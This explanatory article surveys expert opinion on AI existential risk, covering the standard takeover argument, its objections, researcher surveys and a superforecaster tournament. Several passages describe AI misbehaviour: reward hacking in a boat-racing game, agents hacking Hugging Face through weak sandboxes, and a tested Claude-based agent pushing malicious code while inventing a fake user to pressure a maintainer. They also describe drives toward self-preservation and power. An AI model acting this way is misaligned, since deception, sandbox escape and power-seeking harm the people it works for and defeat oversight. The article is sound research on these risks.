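# Do experts think AI existential risk is a well-founded concern or a conceptual confusion?

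## What exactly do the experts disagree about?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Such a loss could occur even if people lived in comfort, if machines made every important decision and people could never regain the power to make them. AI safety work is research and policy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, especially loss of human control. Specialists disagree about whether the danger exists, how large it is and whether the safety work does any good. Some also doubt that the question makes sense.

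Two statements from the autumn of 2026 show how far apart the experts are. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. On 9 September, on joining OpenAI's board, he wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. In an interview *Fortune* published on 1 October, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human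 extinction*).

Strictly speaking, LeCun and Christiano were answering different questions. LeCun was talking about extinction, while Christiano was talking about loss of control, after which he thinks most people could die. LeCun also addressed loss of control in Seoul on 12 October, when he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

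Christiano's 15% is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. People informally call a credence in AI catastrophe "P(doom)", and such a number means little unless we know when it was given, which outcome it covers and what conditions it assumes. Hinton's reported figures, for example, vary widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, and elsewhere more than 50% for "the existential threat". *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports his estimate as 10–20% over three decades.

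Christiano's later figures need the same care. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience on 9 November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, which assumes that governments and companies don't slow it down. A week later, in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk for the coming year nearer 10% than 1%, without that condition. September's 4% is also nearer 10% than 1% as a ratio, so he may not have changed his mind.

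Neither view is new. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task designs a still better one, which does the same. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need make, so long as it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Around 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the few details he published. Of those who answered a question about an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.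 Michie did not report how many people answered, so these proportions are rough. His respondents disagreed about the risk even though few of them thought human-level machines were close: 1% chose ten years, 17% twenty, and 44% fifty or longer.

### The standard argument

Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, organise the case for concern around four questions: why AI would seek power, how it would get it, why that would end badly, and why anyone would release such a system. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects catastrophe, make five claims, the last about policy. Their shared argument has six steps.

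1. People can build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. The usual route passes through artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work, so that one system could replace an accountant, a translator and a programmer. Nothing obliges progress to stop there. In the board game Go, as Bensinger and colleagues recount, programs needed about a year to go from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest every time.

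2. These systems will pursue goals. A calculator has none in the relevant sense. An assistant that finds a flight sold out, tries another airline and then rearranges the hotel is choosing its actions by where they lead.

3. Some of the goals will be wrong. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and it can fail in simple settings. Developers once rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game; it steered in circles collecting points and never finished the race. More intelligence would not cure this if the orthogonality thesis is true, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine could be a mathematician of genius and care about nothing except theorems. Hinton's plain version, as Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes it, is that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very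 different things.

4. Systems with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power. This is instrumental convergence. The theorem-proving machine has no love of money, but money would pay for research assistants and computers, and it can prove nothing once somebody switches it off.

5. Developers will build and release such systems anyway. A company that believes its rival is six months ahead has a reason to cut its testing short. A system might also behave well in tests and badly afterwards, in which case a careful company would release it too.

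6. The systems will gain enough power that people cannot stop them, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. They might outwit people, or outnumber them, since software is cheap to copy. People might also hand the power over, as an army would by giving AI command of its drones.

The argument requires an AI that is good at the tasks that win power and whose aims leave too little room for people. The AI need not be conscious or hate anyone. Bales and colleagues advise reading the argument as a case that the risk is plausible, well short of proof.

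Christiano adds a claim about speed, which the six steps leave open. Once AI can do all of AI research, each improvement yields more and better automated researchers, which make the next improvement. He thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. If he is right, developers would have only months to solve the problem in step 3, for systems far more capable than any they had tested. The six steps may still hold if progress is slower, but developers would then have time to notice mistakes.

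### Three kinds of objection

A conceptual objection is that the argument uses shifting or ill-defined concepts, so it fails whatever the facts are. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose 2021 paper Bales and colleagues discuss, accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence understood as skill in finding means to ends. But they hold that a machine able to threaten humanity would need a richer intelligence, one that includes reflecting on its own goals, and that the thesis is false of this richer kind. They therefore object to the move from step 1 to step 3, which may use "intelligence" in two different senses. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has a similar objection to step 4, which he thinks sounds right mainly because people imagine machines as people. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan objects to the vocabulary as a whole. In an interview with Cerf (2026), in *Michael I.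 Jordan on AI*, he declined to call superintelligence an absurd concept but did call it "a science-fiction term".

Someone who makes an empirical objection accepts that the argument makes sense but disputes its facts. LeCun's case in Seoul was mostly empirical. He said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear. These claims bear on steps 1 and 6. He also said that developers can adjust language models to withhold dangerous answers, and that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building a jet aircraft. These bear on steps 3 and 5. Christiano worries about systems that do not yet exist, so LeCun's remark about gradual progress bears on his argument, but the remark about present systems does not. Whether progress will be gradual may be a crux between them, meaning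 a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the main dispute.

Other empirical objections concern the early steps. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change a good deal, but they reject the idea, which steps 1 and 2 encourage, that AI is a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people can build advanced AI without the relevant kind of goals, and would be wise to. If developers did this, step 2 would fail, and so would the rest of the argument. The main reply, from Bales and colleagues, is that companies will want goal-directed systems because they are useful.

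A priority objection is that the risk, real or not, deserves less attention now than other problems. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, drew wide coverage by saying that people in the leading laboratories believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and that constant attention to the end of the world has made matters worse. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says the public is meanwhile overlooking data centers and AI weapons. Both dispute the inference that usually follows step 6, that the danger should come near the top of the public agenda, but neither complaint refutes any of the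 six steps. Marcus also makes the empirical claim that extinction by 2030 will not happen, but a person could agree with him about 2030 and still worry about 2050.

### Improbable or confused

The claims "the probability is low" and "the question is confused" are incompatible as they stand. Someone who calls the probability low accepts that each step means something definite but doubts at least one of them. Small doubts about each step compound. A reader who gives each of the six steps an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 26%, while one who gives each step 50% arrives at under 2%. These inputs are only an illustration, but they show how two people can differ about seventeenfold while agreeing on what every step means. Ordinary evidence can bring them closer, such as experiments on AI systems, the record of other technologies, or predictions by superforecasters,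 who are generalists with unusually accurate records on short-term questions about world events.

Someone who thinks the question is confused cannot consistently give it a probability, even a low one, and experiments will not help until somebody says what they are meant to measure. It does help to replace the disputed term and check whether the argument still follows. Bales and colleagues do this by replacing unified general intelligence with "supercapability", meaning high skill at whatever tasks are useful for gaining power. Christiano did the same for the outcome in a talk in Toronto. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own are in control, and anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This definition does not mention intelligence, and observers could tell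 whether it had been met, so a critic who finds the argument confused must locate the confusion in the steps that lead to a takeover.

In practice, the two doubts are easy to mistake for each other. LeCun and Jordan both say "science fiction", but LeCun gives reasons why the feared outcome will not happen, while Jordan objects first to the wording and then to the harm done when such talk dominates public debate. Surveys can also hide the difference. In a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because it provoked resistance, and asked instead about machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. The researchers persuaded this expert to answer anyway, so the results include the expert's dates and percentages, which do not show the objection.

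### Whether the risk is real, and whether safety work reduces it

Experts who are convinced of the danger can still doubt the proposed remedies. Christiano has spent much of his career on alignment, but according to Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Field reports that he and Hinton described learning from human feedback, a method Christiano helped invent, as a temporary band-aid. He still expects better grading of AI behaviour to help for the next few generations of models, and hopes AI systems will find the rest of the solution themselves. Bensinger and colleagues are more pessimistic, and expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They have little faith in technical safety work to prevent this, and a good deal in government policy.

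LeCun, by contrast, sees no danger of a takeover, partly because he has great confidence in safety engineering. When Forlini asked him about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain such agents, and called incidents of this kind "totally preventable". Building better sandboxes is safety work, whatever he thinks of the people usually called safety researchers.

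The two questions also need different evidence. In Toronto, Christiano described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public site, then invented a fake user to pressure the human maintainer into accepting it. This case is relevant to step 3 because the agent pursued its task by means that nobody wanted. But it cannot show whether any safety technique works. To test that, researchers would have to run comparable systems with and without the technique and count how often each one cheats.

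## How many AI researchers think the risk is serious?

In surveys, the typical AI researcher puts a small but real probability on catastrophe, thinks AI will probably do more good than harm, and worries mainly about other things. Christiano and LeCun hold unusually firm views, and statements like theirs can make researchers seem more split into two camps than the surveys suggest.

Four surveys supply most of the evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) asked published researchers in 2023 how probable an AI catastrophe was. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) put an open-ended question to a larger group in summer 2024. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. The most recent, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial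 Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), had specialists rate 24 separate dangers.

| Survey | Who answered | Fieldwork | Response rate | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues | 5–24 October 2023 | 15% | Probability that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5% |
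| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | 20 June–22 July 2024 | 7.6%, counting everyone who started | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field | 111 people with training or jobs in machine learning | Published 2025 | About 10% | Agreement with nine statements about AI and safety | 77% want researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% call those risks overstated |
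| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI harms | September–November 2025 | 20% of those invited directly | Probability of five levels of harm by 2030, for each risk | At least 10% for "catastrophic" harm from 18 of 24 risks |

### A median of 5%

Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to about 20,000 people, which was everyone they could reach who had recently published at any of five major AI conferences or in one journal. They paid each participant about $50.

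Each respondent answered one of three versions of the extinction question, assigned at random. The general version, shown in the table, drew a median of 5%, as did a version limited to the next 100 years. The third version asked about extinction or disempowerment through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and drew a median of 10%. This should not exceed the general figure, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause either outcome. No individual was inconsistent, since each saw only one version, but people apparently find the outcome easier to believe when the question supplies a cause. Nearly all respondents also gave a probability for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example, and the median was again 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

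*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the general version of the question, about three times the median. The mean is higher because a minority of the 1,321 answers were very high. A writer who quotes the mean will therefore make the risk look much larger than one who quotes the median.

Many respondents were neither confident optimists nor confident pessimists. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones if AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a similar result from Bao and colleagues, who surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits.

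Grace and colleagues also asked about the feedback loop that worries Christiano. They described an argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would become vastly better than people at all professions was only 10% within two years of first surpassing them, and 60% within thirty years. The typical researcher in 2023 therefore took an intelligence explosion seriously but expected slower progress.

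Respondents' answers about dates were inconsistent. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Wording also affected the answers. Respondents who named a year for a 50% chance averaged 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years averaged 34. Grace and colleagues warn against treating the predictions as a reliable guide to what will happen. The predictions are better evidence of what researchers believe, and they refute the old claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

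These figures are also three years old. AI Impacts has since published its 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle sums up the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The median risk estimate barely moved between 2016 and 2023, even though AI changed enormously, so faster progress alone is weak evidence that the typical researcher now gives a much higher figure.

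### The people who did not answer

About 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted answered at least one question, and 14% reached the last one. At least half of those who finished gave a probability of 5% or more. This establishes only that between about 7% and 93% of the researchers contacted hold such a view, depending on what the others think. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much the survey's result depends on the assumption that people who ignored the invitation think much like those who accepted it.

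A reader commenting under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, gave a reason to doubt that assumption: researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* introduced a wider audience to the suspicion that the results lean towards alarm.

Self-selection can produce large effects. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of Grace's question, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. They had changed the wording slightly, and more than two years of AI progress had passed, but they also name self-selection as a likely cause of the difference.

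Grace answered the critics in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known that the survey covered extinction. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions then left, and they could see no more than three pages. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. There also cannot have been many committed safety researchers among the respondents, since only 10.3% said they had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought.

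Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little". The median probability they gave for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. They had no cause to promote, and many had probably never heard of AI Impacts, so it is very unlikely that worried enthusiasts produced the result.

It is weaker evidence against the opposite bias, in which people decline because they see such surveys as advocacy. In 2024 Grace's team gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Twelve answers from tens of thousands of people are too few to show how common that motive is. Grace accepts that some bias may remain, and suggests paying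 a few respondents much more than $50 to learn whether reluctant people answer differently, which would be a better test than arguing further about the invitation.

Another doubt is whether people who write 5% mean it literally. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues found that one group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when the researchers first listed rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. This is a good defence of the median, but it doesn't show whether many respondents had a settled probability in mind before they were asked.

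### Credence and salience

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a broader group, and their respondents include people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI preprints between January 2020 and February 2024 and invited a random sample of 99,516, without offering payment.

The researchers asked people what one thing worried them most and sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. The largest was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was well down the list at 3.4%.

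That figure slightly understates concern about existential catastrophe, because two related categories include some of the same fears. "Alignment and control" accounted for 4.0% of answers, and "disempowerment", which includes the loss of human agency, for 1.0%. An answer could fall into up to three categories, so some answers may be counted more than once, and the three categories together cover at most 8.4% of answers. At that maximum, these fears would be about as common as worries about misinformation.

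Half of one sample gave catastrophe a probability of 5% or more, while few people in the other named it. These results are compatible because the two surveys measured different things. Grace and colleagues asked how likely catastrophe was, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked what came first to mind when people thought about what might go wrong. A researcher who saw a 5% chance that AI will one day end human control of the future, and a 60% chance that it will fill the next election with fabricated videos, could honestly answer "5%" to Grace and "misinformation" to O'Donovan. Another might put extinction at 1% and still name it as the greatest worry, because nothing could be worse.

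Grace's respondents gave extinction a median probability of 5%, and many also worried about more ordinary harms. More than half thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. For each of the eleven scenarios they considered, at least a third said the same, according to AI Impacts.

O'Donovan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their 3%, that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase, and not as potential superintelligence. This is doubtful because 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the questionnaire didn't define the term and people may have had quite different systems in mind. Worries about existential risk or alignment were more common among those who thought AGI inevitable (5% against 1%), but still rare. Many researchers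 seem to expect very capable AI and to worry mostly about what people will do with it.

Each team has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's team treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and the variety of their views. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. The complaint about probabilities seems partly justified, since forecasts differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about "every task" or "every occupation". Their claim that the survey leaves no room for other ways of framing risk is hard to reconcile with its eleven scenarios. On the organisation's reputation, Grace reports that in 2022 she varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations and saw no systematic difference in response, though she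 concedes that this was not a careful experiment.

Grace was responding to an earlier report of the O'Donovan survey. She noted that its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for her own survey, and found no reported effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. She also objected that outsiders could not see how the team had chosen its population, and that the team had apparently discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues address some of these criticisms in their March 2026 paper, where they describe how they built the list and explain that they kept only completed questionnaires from people who had given consent.

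The dispute over response rates arises because the two sides count respondents differently. Of the people O’Donovan and colleagues invited, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% appear in the analysis. Grace's 15% covers everyone who entered any response, so it should be compared with the 7.6%, and is about twice as high. Grace's completion rate of 14% is more than twice the 5.3%. Even so, non-response is a significant concern for both surveys. O’Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in questions like theirs are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

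### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Neither of these surveys explains why researchers disagree. To investigate this, Field collected common objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, turned them into nine statements, and asked people how far they agreed. Field invited 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since an engineer can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want colleagues to work on it. For the same reason, we can infer little from the 77% about how probable these researchers think a catastrophe is.

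Field found that certain beliefs tend to go together, forming two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The two groups disagree about steps 2 and 4 of the standard argument, which concern goals and the means that any goal requires.

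Still, the data show a less clean split than "two outlooks" suggests. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation reached 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many people must hold some beliefs from each outlook. Among all respondents, 37% thought future AI would be a tool without goals, 35% thought people could always turn it off, and 51% expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation.

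Many researchers also doubted step 1. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific, technical and mathematical research than the best human scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Both polls predate the models of 2026, and new models could change opinions on this.

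Field found that many AI experts barely know the vocabulary of AI safety. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. For scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the share was 58%, and for the alignment problem it was a third. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) People who knew these terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

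Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. This could be true, but the same correlation would appear if scepticism caused the unfamiliarity, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. Joining a community of AI safety researchers could also cause both familiarity and concern, because people who join will pick up the community's terms and its worries. The survey included members of a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also funded the study.

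One part of the study could have separated these explanations. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then had them rate the statements again. If ignorance caused unconcern, the warnings should have raised concern more than the news article did. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to establish any effect. The test was weak because only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per text, and they read for only a few minutes. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the concepts to them.

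The comparison between safety researchers and everyone else is even weaker. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people. Their nine average ratings all match multiples of one-seventh (such as 1.86, 4.29 and 3.57), so apparently only seven of them rated the statements. Those seven strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, as one would expect, but they are too few to represent safety researchers in general.

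### Catastrophes far short of extinction

Saeri and colleagues report numbers that sound much more alarming. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. The participants came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers.

For each risk within their expertise, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the highest level, "catastrophic", if companies and governments took no further measures. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, had the highest estimate, 21.5%. The estimate for AI misalignment was about 17%, or 9% if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions.

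These figures are about four times Grace's 5% from two years earlier, but they include much less severe harms, so the difference may not reflect growing alarm. A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A million people are about one in 8,000 of those alive. COVID-19 killed several times that many without threatening the survival of the species, and a purely financial disaster could qualify without killing anyone. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after learning that some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

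The participants were also a selected group. All specialised in AI harms, some had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they knew best. Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be more worried than experts in general. The study is more informative about which dangers specialists rank highest, though the rankings differed between concern and expected severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth when participants chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, but only twentieth by expected severity.

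### Laboratory staff and the statements they sign

Most of this evidence comes mainly from university researchers. They made up two thirds of Field's sample, and 77% of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The few people building the most capable systems may see the risk differently. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) presents interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Those at universities were more sceptical than those at companies that it would lead to explosive growth. The interviews are too few to measure the size of that gap, but they suggest that surveys of academics may understate concern inside the companies, at least on this point.

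The public record of what the companies' own staff think consists mainly of signed statements. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* of May 2023, which says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it. The organisers kept it short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. The brevity also limits what we can learn from the signatures, since someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign in good conscience.

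The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,171 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow it deliberately. The statement does not mention extinction or call for a slowdown now.

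Signatories gave quite different reasons in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and asked that AI serve the public interest. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. Signatures do this well, because an employee who worries privately may say nothing for fear of being alone, and a list of a thousand colleagues removes that fear.

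A list of signatures doesn't show what proportion of researchers agree. Grace knows how many people she wrote to, but nobody has counted those who read *Pacing the Frontier* and declined to sign. Some will have disagreed with it, while others may have agreed but preferred to keep out of politics. Signatures also aren't independent of one another, since an employee whose chief executive has signed may find it easier to sign than to explain why not. Critics suspect a commercial motive too, because calling AI dangerously powerful also advertises it.

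Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 was harder to explain as advertising. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that his colleagues' fear was real and "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press. Leaving a well-paid job is good evidence that he was sincere. It doesn't show that he was right about the risk, and his account of his colleagues' views is only his impression of the people he knew.

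Others in the industry soon spoke up. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, counted Christiano's statement among the responses, although it was about loss of control, not extinction.

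Both 10% estimates are at least twice the 2023 median, but they come from people who chose to speak. LeCun and Marcus, who disagreed in public that autumn, also chose to speak. A survey could check Coxon's claim about what laboratory staff believe. It would need an anonymous questionnaire, sent to all research staff at each company, with separate questions about extinction and loss of control and a fixed date for each.

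## What do trained forecasters predict, and why do they not converge with specialists?

Surveys like Grace's collect quick answers from people whose skill at prediction nobody has tested. Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to improve on this by recruiting people with measured records of accuracy, giving them months to think, and paying for good forecasts and good arguments. In the largest tournament on existential risk, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at about an eighth of the AI specialists' figure, and the two groups were still far apart after four months of debate.

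### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. The superforecasters had proved accurate in Tetlock's earlier research on short-run questions, such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. Thirty-two of the specialists worked on AI, and the rest studied nuclear, biological or climate risks, or long-run threats in general.

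Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and specialists with specialists, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
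3. The organisers merged the two kinds of team, and everybody revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members made their final revisions.

Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts about extinction, so they paid cash to the participants whose explanations teammates voted most helpful, and tried bonuses for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. Accuracy could later be checked on dozens of shorter-run questions, some due to resolve by 2024.

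These were the final median forecasts for 2100. A "catastrophe" here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. In forecasts about a single hazard, "specialists" means people who specialize in that hazard.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
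| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about the same | 1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% | 6 |

Forecasters and specialists disagreed most about AI when the gap is measured in percentage points, but as a ratio they disagreed almost as much about nuclear war. AI is therefore less of a special case than the percentage-point gap makes it seem. The two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural hazards, which have a record going back millions of years. Karger takes this agreement as a sign that specialists do not exaggerate every small probability. That seems right, although it rests on a single question.

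The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile civilisation is in general.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard on biological catastrophes, but warns that they may still be wrong. The tournament's organisers advertised for participants and chose among those who applied, and 42% of the specialists, against 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has taken AI risk seriously for years. The 3% figure therefore comes from AI specialists who were unusually interested in existential risk. Even so, it is no higher than the median of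 5% for extinction or disempowerment that a more ordinary group of researchers gave in Grace's survey a year later.

### Four months without agreement

The AI specialists' median forecast for extinction from AI fell from 6% at the first stage to 3% at the last, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the specialists' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start. Karger gives even this change little weight, partly because news during those months may have caused it.

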